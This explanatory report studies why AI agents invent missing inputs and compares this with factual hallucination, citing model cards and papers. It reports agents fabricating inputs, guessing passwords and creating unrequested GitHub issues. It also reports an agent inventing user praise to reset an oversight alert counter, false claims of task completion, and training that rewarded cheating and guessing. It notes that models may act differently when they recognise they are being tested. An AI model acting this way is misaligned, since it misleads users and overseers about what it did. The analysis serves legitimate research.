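Deference to the user might also contribute to both errors. In one factual test, Anthropic asks about a made-up concept directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that assumes it exists ("How is X usually applied?"). A request to summarise a missing attachment similarly assumes that the attachment is there. If deference explained both errors, the model that best avoids one should also best avoid the other. But Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on the made-up concepts and worse on the missing context. Mythos Preview also did better in a third test, where the user suggests a wrong answer to a science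 or mathematics problem.

Another test in the card is closer to an agent's work. Anthropic gives the model a deliberately impossible computer task, such as tagging a GitHub issue (an entry in a software project's list of problems) that does not exist. The model should report the problem and wait, but an overeager model creates a new issue, tags it and doesn't tell the user. Opus 4.8 did such things less than any earlier Claude model, whether its instructions encouraged or discouraged them. It was also the model that guessed least about facts, which favours a trait common to both errors, or at least a generally more cautious model.

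Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims.

### Mythos 5.1 and the clearest split

The strongest evidence for separate weaknesses comes from Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Its net score on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics, was 0.57, slightly below that of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the error bars. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

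The measured scores imply that the model guessed more readily than before when it did not know the answer. It gave more right answers, which left fewer questions that it could either get wrong or decline to answer. It also gave more wrong answers, so it must have answered a larger share of those remaining questions. With a net score of 0.57, it cannot have given wrong answers to more than 21.5% of all questions, even if it never abstained.

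Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs "significantly less" than previous models in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit. In this audit, another AI model, the investigator, probes the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, rather than with the sets of 500 prompts. The sessions are based on some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigator can play the user, write the instructions, and supply tools and make up their results, or connect the model to a real but isolated computer. A judge model then reads each session and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including input hallucination.

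At face value, the model became more willing to guess at facts and less willing to make up inputs. A single readiness to fill gaps can't explain both changes. (Mythos 5.1 was also less honest than recent models when instructions pushed it to assert things it had itself identified as false, which complicates any account based on general honesty.)

How relevant this is to the courier booking depends on what the audit counts as input hallucination. Anthropic defines it there as hallucinating or materially misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". That includes misquoting a file the model has in front of it, where no information is missing. The definition clearly covers an agent that falsely claims the user gave an address, but it may not cover one that enters "22 Station Road" in the form without saying where the address came from.

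In another test in the same card, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen and supplied no username or password. Every model tested, including Mythos 5.1, guessed at the login details in every attempt, using common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded such guessing.

A guessed password is an invented input, but it is easier to catch than a guessed address because a login screen rejects a wrong password, while a courier form accepts a wrong address. An agent that tries "admin123" is also not claiming that the user told it to. Mythos 5.1 did no better than its predecessors on this test. Its better audit score probably reflects more accurate statements about what it had been given, and it would be risky to read it as a general reluctance to fill empty fields.

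While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found a case that does fit the audit's definition. An agent running Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic puts erratic behaviour of this general kind at under 0.001% of monitored responses. In the same monitoring, it found a few instances in which the model replaced an internal web address with a slightly different one, altering a value it had been given rather than filling in a missing one.

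Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false claims to have finished a task, which seems to be part of a longer trend. Anthropic checked training sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, and the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5. The comparison is rough because the models trained on different mixtures of tasks. Still, it suggests grouping invented user messages with false reports of success, since in both cases the model misreports its own session. These two errors may have more in common with each other than either has with a factual error such as a wrong founding year.

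### Unanswerable questions outside Anthropic

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has tested models on missing material. It removed the images from questions about images. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare several kinds of unanswerable question. It combines 20 datasets, including questions whose answers are unknown, questions that leave out necessary information, and questions with false premises. Some of the incomplete questions are ordinary mathematics and science problems from which the researchers removed the information needed to solve them.

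Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly any better at abstaining. Larger models know more facts, so recognising that a question has no answer seems to be a different ability from knowing answers. They also found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where such training is supposed to help.

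When a change in training makes models worse at noticing several kinds of unanswerable question, that is some evidence for a shared cause. But an average over 20 datasets can hide large differences between them. The "unknown" questions also differ from the closed-book ones, because many ask about things nobody knows. The courier company's founding year, by contrast, is in a public register, and a model that gets it wrong has failed to recognise the limits of its own memory. A model might readily admit that nobody knows how many species are undiscovered, but still confidently give 1987 as the company's founding year.

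*AbstentionBench* tests answers to questions, not tool calls. A model given a word problem with a missing number only has to write that the number is missing. An agent making a booking is under a different kind of pressure, because it needs to fill in a required field to complete the task.

### Six relatives and one judge

The small number of models limits all of these comparisons. Each score is fairly precise, because with 500 prompts the sampling error on a score such as 93.8% is about two percentage points either way. But in testing whether the two errors vary together across models, each model is only one data point. With six models, the correlation between the two error rates would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test. One company made all six using overlapping methods and data, so they provide less evidence than six independently developed models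 would.

The key result for Mythos 5.1 also compares measurements from two different kinds of test. Anthropic measured its factual errors with a fixed quiz and its input errors with an audit of simulated conversations. The audit's judge scores every conversation for input hallucination, even one about personal finance in which nothing was missing, so the average depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They can show that Mythos 5.1 made up inputs less than its predecessors did in these scenarios, but not how often it does so, or whether the fall was larger than the rise in wrong factual answers.

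Mythos 5 was the judge in the Mythos 5.1 audit. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, because all the models compared were Claude models. A more plausible concern is that the judge shares a weakness with the models it assessed. To detect an invented input, a judge must notice that something is missing from a long record, and a judge that tends to overlook such absences will miss them in the sessions it reads. Gurram's model judges had a similar weakness when they accepted fluent weather reports for the wrong city.

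Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the November 2026 post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema collected Anthropic's figures on how often a model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made during the audit. This happened in 32% of sessions for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

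Test awareness could affect the two errors unequally. A model that recognises a closed-book quiz as a test may see a reason to attempt an answer, as a student would. A simulated user who forgets an attachment may look like a trap, and a model that suspects a trap will check what it has been given. Better recognition of tests could therefore produce the split seen in Mythos 5.1, with more guesses at facts and fewer invented inputs, even if neither tendency had changed in ordinary use. The published figures don't settle whether this happened, but the difference in test awareness between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is small, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

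The prompts are less representative of real requests than their number suggests. Many of the 500-prompt cases are conspicuously missing information, and the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of agents working with other agents. Anthropic also lists impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. An agent faces such a task when it needs an address that it can neither look up nor ask for.

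A more decisive experiment would test each model on both kinds of gap. The model would receive a question about an obscure courier company and a request to book one of its vans, with no address given. Both would run in the same software, and the model would be equally free to ask or decline. Researchers would measure the share of each kind of gap that the model filled, and repeat the test with models from many developers. They could then see whether the models that invent facts, such as the year 1987, also invent task inputs, such as the address 22 Station Road.

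## Do the statistical causes of false facts also explain invented inputs?

Comparing models' error rates has not settled whether false facts and invented inputs have a common cause. Another approach is to see how much of the best-known explanation of false facts applies to a missing address. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives that explanation. The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, although it was told to answer only if it knew.

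The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and becomes a base model. The second concerns post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, and the tests developers use to judge it.

### Why clean training text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only on true text can still write false text. They compare the task of writing a valid response with the task of judging whether a given response is valid. A model that writes well can also judge, because it gives valid responses a higher probability than invalid ones. Writing valid text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it, and where recognition is impossible, the model will make errors in what it writes.

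To make this precise, let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. In an imagined test, half the items are genuine text and half are errors picked at random from E. The model's verdict on an item is "valid" if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is how often its verdicts are wrong. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all texts it rates above 1/|E| with how often such texts really occur.

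The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above it adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. If δ is small, the total probability the model assigns to texts below the threshold is close to their share of genuine text. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors make up the rest.

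Suppose a model has to name a courier company's founding year from 100 candidates, and its training text always answers such questions but never mentions this company. The valid responses are the right year and "I don't know", and there are 99 wrong years. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives every year 1/100, just under the threshold of 1/99, so it classifies the right year as invalid along with the wrong ones and misclassifies half the test. The bound is then 1 − 2/99, or about 98%, and the model's actual error rate is 99%.

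The result assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the set of plausible texts is finite. It holds for any model that estimates the probability of text, whether or not it works word by word. But it guarantees errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because a model that gave the high-rated texts too much or too little probability could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

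Post-training can change that. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

The founding year is an example of what Kalai and colleagues call an arbitrary fact, one that no pattern in other facts would reveal. For such facts they derive a floor that depends on how often each fact appears in training. Let s be the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and let |E| now be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

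error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, each with 364 wrong dates, and N is a billion, the floor is about 19%, less δ. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If many birthdays appear once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a base model that imitates confident statements about birthdays will have to make those up.

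This fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since training text repeats them constantly. It fits invented references less well, because models are notorious for making them up even though authors and libraries list the same publications in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revise the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and suggest that models may invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

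An earlier form of the result, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out both prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) re-examines that version and separates two easily confused conclusions, that a calibrated model must hallucinate and that it does so at a particular rate. The lower bound on the rate includes an error term that grows with the size of the training corpus. Once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out, the bound is uninformative without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining which facts are at risk than for predicting a given model's error rate.

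### What happens when "I don't know" scores nothing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests work against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − c(1 − p)

by guessing. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

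| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Guess only if confidence exceeds | Expected score from a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, while one gave partial credit for "I don't know". Anthropic's net score sets the penalty at c = 1, so guessing at 51% confidence still scores better on average than abstaining.

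The 2026 version includes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions, first in the ordinary way and then with a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the share of right answers, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to c = 1, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores.

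At c = 3 and c = 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Stating the penalty helps only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

None of this shows that scoring caused the guessing in the first place. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested that idea on invented references, using 900 questions and 12 versions of open models from before and after various stages of post-training. Post-training went with a rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations raised it further in the post-trained models, though not in the three base models in that set. (The low base rate need not mean that base models are more truthful. They may simply have offered fewer references.)

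Before collecting any data, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where fabricating was most tempting. The experiment did not show this, even after three more model versions increased its power to detect the effect. Naboulsi concludes that fabrication is "possibly, but not proven" to be a way of gaming the reward, because models that had only learned to follow instructions could produce the same results. An experiment that changes the reward during training would provide much stronger evidence. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, calls for trials that randomly assign models to different rewards. These trials would measure hallucination, useful answers and needless abstention on the same questions, since a model can cut its errors to zero by refusing to answer anything.

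### Uncertainty that more training cannot remove

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it could not. A model's uncertainty about the founding year is epistemic. Its uncertainty about the office address is harder to classify. It looks aleatoric because no amount of public text would resolve it, but the model could resolve it by asking the user.

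Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the old division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty breaks down for this reason once a model can hold a conversation. At any fixed moment, what the user has written so far leaves the address open, and that uncertainty is irreducible. It becomes reducible if the agent may ask the user, and irreducible again if the agent stops asking. The label therefore depends on what the analyst treats as changeable.

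They propose a separate category, underspecification, for information the user has not given. Their example is a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, since the answer depends on the country. They write that such gaps cannot be "trained away" because the gaps arise when somebody uses the model, and even a model that knew every release date would not know which country the user meant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts this distinction between what a user left out and what a model does not know.

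In practice, it matters whether training or a search could remove the uncertainty, or only the user or their records could. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a plain-language post on the Kalai paper, makes the related point that some factual questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size, so accuracy will never reach 100%, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

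Kirchhof and colleagues also consider the objection that a model could learn to ask for users' details simply by predicting the next line, if it were trained on enough conversations in which customer-service staff collect the same details from callers. They largely accept this for standard forms, but warn that a model that has learned only the routine may ask for something the user has already provided. Training may therefore well teach an agent to ask for a user's address, even though it can't supply the address itself.

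### Which steps apply to a missing address?

Kalai and colleagues define an error by what the prompt and response reveal, and they leave mistakes that depend on "hidden context" to future work. For example, if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles, nobody could identify the mistake from the question and answer. Whether 22 Station Road is the right address also depends on hidden context, because two users in different offices could send the same courier request.

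The grounding test avoids this difficulty because it compares the agent's output only with what the agent was given. Suppose we count any unsupported address as an error and a question to the user as valid. The inequality still holds, but it no longer makes errors unavoidable. A classifier cannot tell from a question about the founding year whether the answer is 1994 or 1987, but for the address it only needs to check whether the value in the booking has a source in the conversation or the files. A good enough model could learn to do that almost perfectly, which would reduce the misclassification rate to nearly zero.

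A weaker model might still fail the check, and the theory covers this kind of failure. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although it could have counted them in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, counts the letters correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error mainly to a poor model, not to missing knowledge. An agent that overlooks an empty field may be making the same kind of mistake, and if so, better models should make it less often.

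Abstaining should also sacrifice fewer valid answers when an input is missing than when a fact is uncertain. In simulated data from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model has to discard 52% of its valid answers to cut its hallucination rate from 25% to 5%. Its confidence is right on average, but many right and wrong answers have similar confidence, so a strict cut-off removes both. An agent doesn't have to rely on confidence to tell whether an address is missing, because it can check its context. It can then decline to invent the address and still book every courier for which it has the details.

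The assumption of error-free training text is more of a problem. A perfect predictor of true text would never give a wrong birthday, because no wrong birthday would occur in the text. But people who write to book a courier give their own address, which is correct but often can't be inferred from anything earlier in the message. A perfect predictor of such messages would continue a new user's booking request with a plausible address, and that address would be invented.

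This is an inference from the theory, and Kalai and colleagues do not make it. If it is right, pretraining encourages both errors in different ways. A base model gets rare facts wrong because its training data contains too little text about them. It might fill in an address it was not given because that data contains many bookings by people who knew which address to enter.

The lower bound on errors set by facts that appear only once in training does not apply to private inputs such as a private address. The bound implies that a model will make fewer mistakes about a fact that appears more often in its training text, but a private address does not appear there at all. The bound does apply when a required value is a public fact, such as the address of a listed company's head office, because a model that has rarely seen the address may enter a wrong one.

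The scoring argument applies to invented inputs almost unchanged. It requires only that a guess might earn credit and that asking earns none, and Kalai and colleagues include requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit under right-or-wrong grading. The strength of the incentive to guess depends on what the grader checks. If it compares the address with the user's real one, a guess will almost never earn the point, though a wrong guess scores no worse than asking. If it checks only that a booking went through, any well-formed address earns full marks, and the incentive is much stronger than it is for a founding year. Rewarding completed tasks during training could have the same effect.

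Where the grader does check the value, the scoring rule suggests that small penalties could discourage much of the guessing. If there are eight plausible hours for a collection and the agent has no reason to prefer one, a guess is right one time in eight and is no longer worthwhile once the penalty for a mistake exceeds one-seventh of a point. For an address, with perhaps a million candidates, almost any penalty is enough. A model that is 60% sure of a founding year will keep guessing until the penalty reaches 1.5 points. This reasoning holds only if the agent recognises that it is guessing, which depends on what happens inside the model.

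### The default signal for "can't answer"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can associate with a concept. A signal for declining to answer factual questions is active by default. If the question names a person or thing that the model recognises, "known entity" features suppress that signal and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the signal stays on and the model declines to answer.

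Lindsey and colleagues found that misfires of this mechanism can cause hallucinations. On this account, a courier company's name might be familiar enough to switch the signal off even though the model never learned when the company was founded. The model would then produce a year instead of declining to answer.

Experiments on other models support the idea that recognition controls whether a model answers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identified internal directions that correspond to known and unknown entities. Adjusting these directions made a model refuse questions about entities it knew and invent details about unknown ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. A follow-up, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reported that a small model asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower confidently placed it in Dubai, and that the same steering worked on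 this wrong answer too. A model can evidently treat an entity as familiar and still recall false information about it.

For a missing input, the counterpart would be a default "can't proceed" signal that switches off only when the agent finds a value for every required field. Whether models have such a signal is conjecture. If they do, it could misfire much as the factual one does. The words "my office" might suppress it because they refer to a definite place, even though they do not give its location. General familiarity with courier bookings might also suppress it, whatever the request leaves out. An agent could also lack such a signal and treat an empty field as more text to complete.

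The closest evidence comes from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten fairly small open models on three sets of questions. Two of the sets involve missing material. In one, the passage provided does not contain the answer, and in the other, the researchers removed a document needed for it. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards answering or abstaining just before it began its reply.

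The models leaned less towards answering when the question had no answer. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the strength of this leaning would rank them correctly about 81% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. But the models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering build up a lead early, which the later components that favour abstaining are often too weak to reverse. Amplifying the abstaining components, even a thousandfold, did not correct most of the mistaken answers.

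If agents work in a similar way, an agent that invents an address may have detected that it was missing and continued anyway. But the models in this study were answering questions, without tools or required fields. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could give an agent the same courier request with and without an address, look for internal features that respond to the difference, and then switch those features on and off. If the agent asked for the address when the features were on and made one up when they were off, that would be good evidence that they signal a missing input. The researchers could then check whether switching the features also changed how often the model guessed at founding years.

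## Why does an agent fill a gap instead of reporting it?

A model asked when a courier company was founded can write "I don't know" instead of a year. An agent that lacks a pickup address can't do this as easily, because it is partway through a task and the booking form accepts only an address. This restriction is one possible reason agents invent inputs. Another is training, if it rewards agents for finishing tasks and not for reporting problems. The agent may also fail to notice that anything is missing.

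### Forms with no room for "unknown"

When software rejects calls that lack a required value, such as an address, an agent can report the gap only by abandoning the call and writing to the user, and some systems don't allow this. The prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* forbids invented values but also tells the model that it must call a given function, and the software forces it to make a call. The model can obey both instructions if it has every required value. If one is missing, the best it can do is submit an incomplete call, because the prompt doesn't give it the option of asking the user.

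A made-up value, however, often goes through. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of online services. Only 15.2% had any rule that a program could check, such as a list of permitted values. The researchers also sent deliberately altered values to live services from 27 vendors. All 111 bad values produced an error when a program could check the rule, but 44 of 61 went through without an error when the rule existed only as a sentence in the documentation.

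The same study shows that models sometimes fill fields a task doesn't require. Li and colleagues gave 12 models a search tool with 20 fields, for tasks that needed only three. One of the other fields was for a marker showing where the next page of results begins, which a model can't know until the service issues it. Two models filled in a field whose value they couldn't know in every call, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see. When the researchers showed only the three relevant fields, the average number filled fell from 5.4 to exactly 3. This kept the models from filling irrelevant fields, but may not have changed their tendency to do so. Because the models behaved so differently when given the same fields, the tool's design can't be the whole explanation.

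Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, built agents for biomedical software that answer multiple-choice questions about each field of a tool call instead of writing the call themselves. The options come from the request and the tool's description, and for a free value such as a file path, they always include "not specified". If a required value is missing, ordinary code prompts the user for it. On 174 requests that each lacked a required value, these agents reported the gap correctly in 86.2% to 93.7% of cases. They invented no values, because they could only choose from the options, but each agent filled the gap with another value from the request in two to six cases.

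Ordinary agents built on nine language models invented the missing value in up to 62.1% of the same requests. Even the most accurate configuration did so in 27.6%. The underlying models probably don't explain the difference, since five of the six multiple-choice models were developed from language models in the comparison group. But the redesign both gave the model a way to answer "not specified" and asked about each field separately, which makes a gap hard to miss. A better test of the "not specified" option alone would let an ordinary agent enter "not provided" in a normal tool call.

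Changing the prompt format doesn't always stop an agent from filling gaps. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that recommends settings for metal 3D printing. With no tool connected, it wrote a fake tool call in 80.4% of runs, and in 17.5% it also made up the result. With a neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared, but 90% of its answers to requests for model outputs still gave numerical predictions, verdicts on defects or recommended settings. Only 5% attributed them to a model or database, so many of the rest may have been estimates from general knowledge, but none mentioned that no prediction model was available.

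### What happens when a detail disappears

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish errors caused by the model from errors caused by poor inputs. They collected 600 reference runs for each of four models, then repeated the runs with 15 different changes. Six altered the tool's documentation, for example by removing a description or giving the wrong data type. Four altered the user's request, and five altered the results that tools returned, for example by renaming labels or corrupting the format.

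The researchers sorted the resulting errors into five types: missing information, unrequested extra information, made-up field names, values in the wrong form, and values that deviate from the task. Made-up field names appeared in at most 3.7% of runs, whatever the researchers changed, so they attribute these errors mainly to the model. The other types depended more on the inputs. For instance, when the documentation gave the wrong data type, 20.5% to 24% of runs contained a value in the wrong form.

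The closest match to the courier request is the removal of a detail from what the user wrote. This table shows how often a value then deviated from the task, with the effect of adding distracting details for comparison:

| Model | Distracting details added | First detail removed | Last detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.7% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
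| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 4.2% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 11.7% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

Xiong, Huang and colleagues conclude that the models made up values so they could call the tool. The models left out needed information much less often, in 2.8% to 10.2% of runs. After information was removed, at most about 12% of the wrong values closely resembled the original wording.

A missing detail triggers these errors but doesn't fully explain them, since a receptionist who received the same request would ask for the detail. The experiment shows which errors need a trigger, but not why the model responds to this one by inventing the detail. The conversations had only one turn, so a question to the user would have gone unanswered. Some agents did better by using another tool to look up the missing value.

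The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Tzanis and Klontzas tested much more recent ordinary agents, which still invented many values.

### Training on complete requests

An agent could learn to fill every field from examples in which the user always supplies every detail. Published methods for generating examples suggest that complete requests are the usual starting point. Like *StateAlign*, *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) creates incomplete requests by removing a detail from complete ones. It then adds a polite question from the assistant and an answer from the user. Researchers would have less need to create these gaps if they were common in the original data.

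The recipe in *SAP* (2026) allows even fewer gaps. The model that generates the data must fill in every required parameter and may leave only some optional ones empty. It must also label the source of each value, and one permitted label, "self_create", marks values it made up. If a later step writes such a value into the user's message, the finished example is grounded, but it has no gap for the assistant to report. Otherwise, the example shows an assistant inventing an input. These recipes are only indirect evidence, because they don't show how many complete requests any particular commercial model was trained on.

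Agents also learn from rewards for completing tasks, and these rewards can favour guessing, just as a factual test does when it gives no credit for "I don't know". Anthropic found a direct example while training Claude Mythos 5.1. A small share of the computer-use tasks opened at a login screen but supplied no login details, and Anthropic observed that these tasks rewarded guessing. It then built the test in which every model guessed on every attempt, using other computer tasks that had not shown this fault in training. Anthropic concluded that the habit had spread well beyond the faulty tasks.

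The explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't show how much of the guessing the faulty tasks caused, because it had no comparison model trained without them. When Anthropic audited its computer-use training more widely, it found that about half of the environments rewarded some kind of cheating or left an opening for it. Earlier checks had missed this partly because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find the openings. Anthropic temporarily removed the affected environments from future training and added tasks that discourage cheating.

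A different training reward can encourage an agent to ask for missing information. In the stock watchlist case, an agent chose Apple although the user had not named a company. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in the same case, an agent trained with a reward that accounts for uncertainty asked for the name first. This single illustrative conversation can't show how large the improvement is, but it suggests that whether an agent fills gaps depends on what training rewards.

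### The Reasoning Trap

The most detailed evidence on training comes from Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*. They asked whether training a model to reason step by step also makes it more likely to invent tools or misuse irrelevant ones. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tools, so no request could be completed properly.

In the first test, the model has no tools, but the user asks it to use one by name. For example, when asked to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with an address-finding tool, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the second test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model passes if it acknowledges that it lacks the right tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the answers and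 counted any direct answer as a hallucination, even one that did not mention a tool.

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on made-up tool tasks, with a step of written reasoning before each call. Its score on those tasks doubled from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool and from 54.7% to 100% with an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then compared other models with and without stronger reasoning:

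| Comparison | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after tool training with reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before and after tool training without reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and a version taught by DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
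| Kimi K2, standard and reasoning versions | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

One control tested whether the model had merely learned to call tools whenever it could. The researchers trained it only on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, and both hallucination rates still rose steadily. Another control kept the tool tasks and the reward but removed the written reasoning, and the rates rose only slightly. A third checked whether training had made the model worse at following instructions in general. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4, while its score on a tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

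The results are good evidence that training for reasoning can increase this kind of invention, but weaker evidence of why. The version trained without reasoning also learned much less, scoring 0.28 on the tool tasks against 0.45 for the version trained with it. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore come from how much the training changed the model rather than from reasoning itself.

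Yin and colleagues also measured how training changed the model's internal activity. Mathematics training changed it more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which could explain the side effect. But tool training changed it similarly on both kinds of input, so this measure doesn't identify a mechanism specific to tools.

Model size matters more than the paper's emphasis suggests. The effect goes in the same direction in every pair, but the largest models start from much lower rates and change by a few percentage points. For Qwen3-8B with no tool, the increase from 4.1% to 5.4% is about four more bad answers out of 296, which could easily be chance.

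The interface may also matter. All these models did worse with an irrelevant tool than with none. The prompt in the irrelevant-tool test explained at length how to make calls, which perhaps encouraged the models to make one. But the requests also differed between the two tests, and that could explain some or all of the difference.

The most important difference from the courier case is that both tests withhold a tool, while an agent that invents an address has the right tool but lacks a value. Tzanis and Klontzas found that switching reasoning on did not eliminate invented values, but they don't report that it consistently made the problem worse. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment on failing tools, written reasoning helped agents catch incomplete data. Training a model to reason may make it more likely to continue when something is missing, but reasoning about a particular task can still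 help it notice a problem.

### Does the agent notice the gap?

The agent may also fail to notice that the address is missing, in which case all these pressures would matter less. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, 2026), a study of software agents, supports this explanation. The models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, even though asking the user for missing information improved their performance by up to 74% over working without interaction.

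Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, found that models are better at judging an action than at holding back from it. In one part of the test, models decided whether a proposed action, such as a refund, should go ahead, be blocked or wait. The models, each running in two software set-ups, were right in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases. In another part, they had to gather the evidence themselves before taking a single action, and succeeded in only 31.3% to 61.1% of cases. Some stopped investigating too early, and some acted before they had established what they needed. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out the action correctly.

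This could mean that an agent detects the gap but fills it to finish the task, or that the question "should this go ahead?" prompts the model to look for a problem it would otherwise have missed. The tasks also differ, because the second part requires an investigation as well as a decision. Lin, Cao and colleagues note that their records show what information an agent had but not what it relied on internally.

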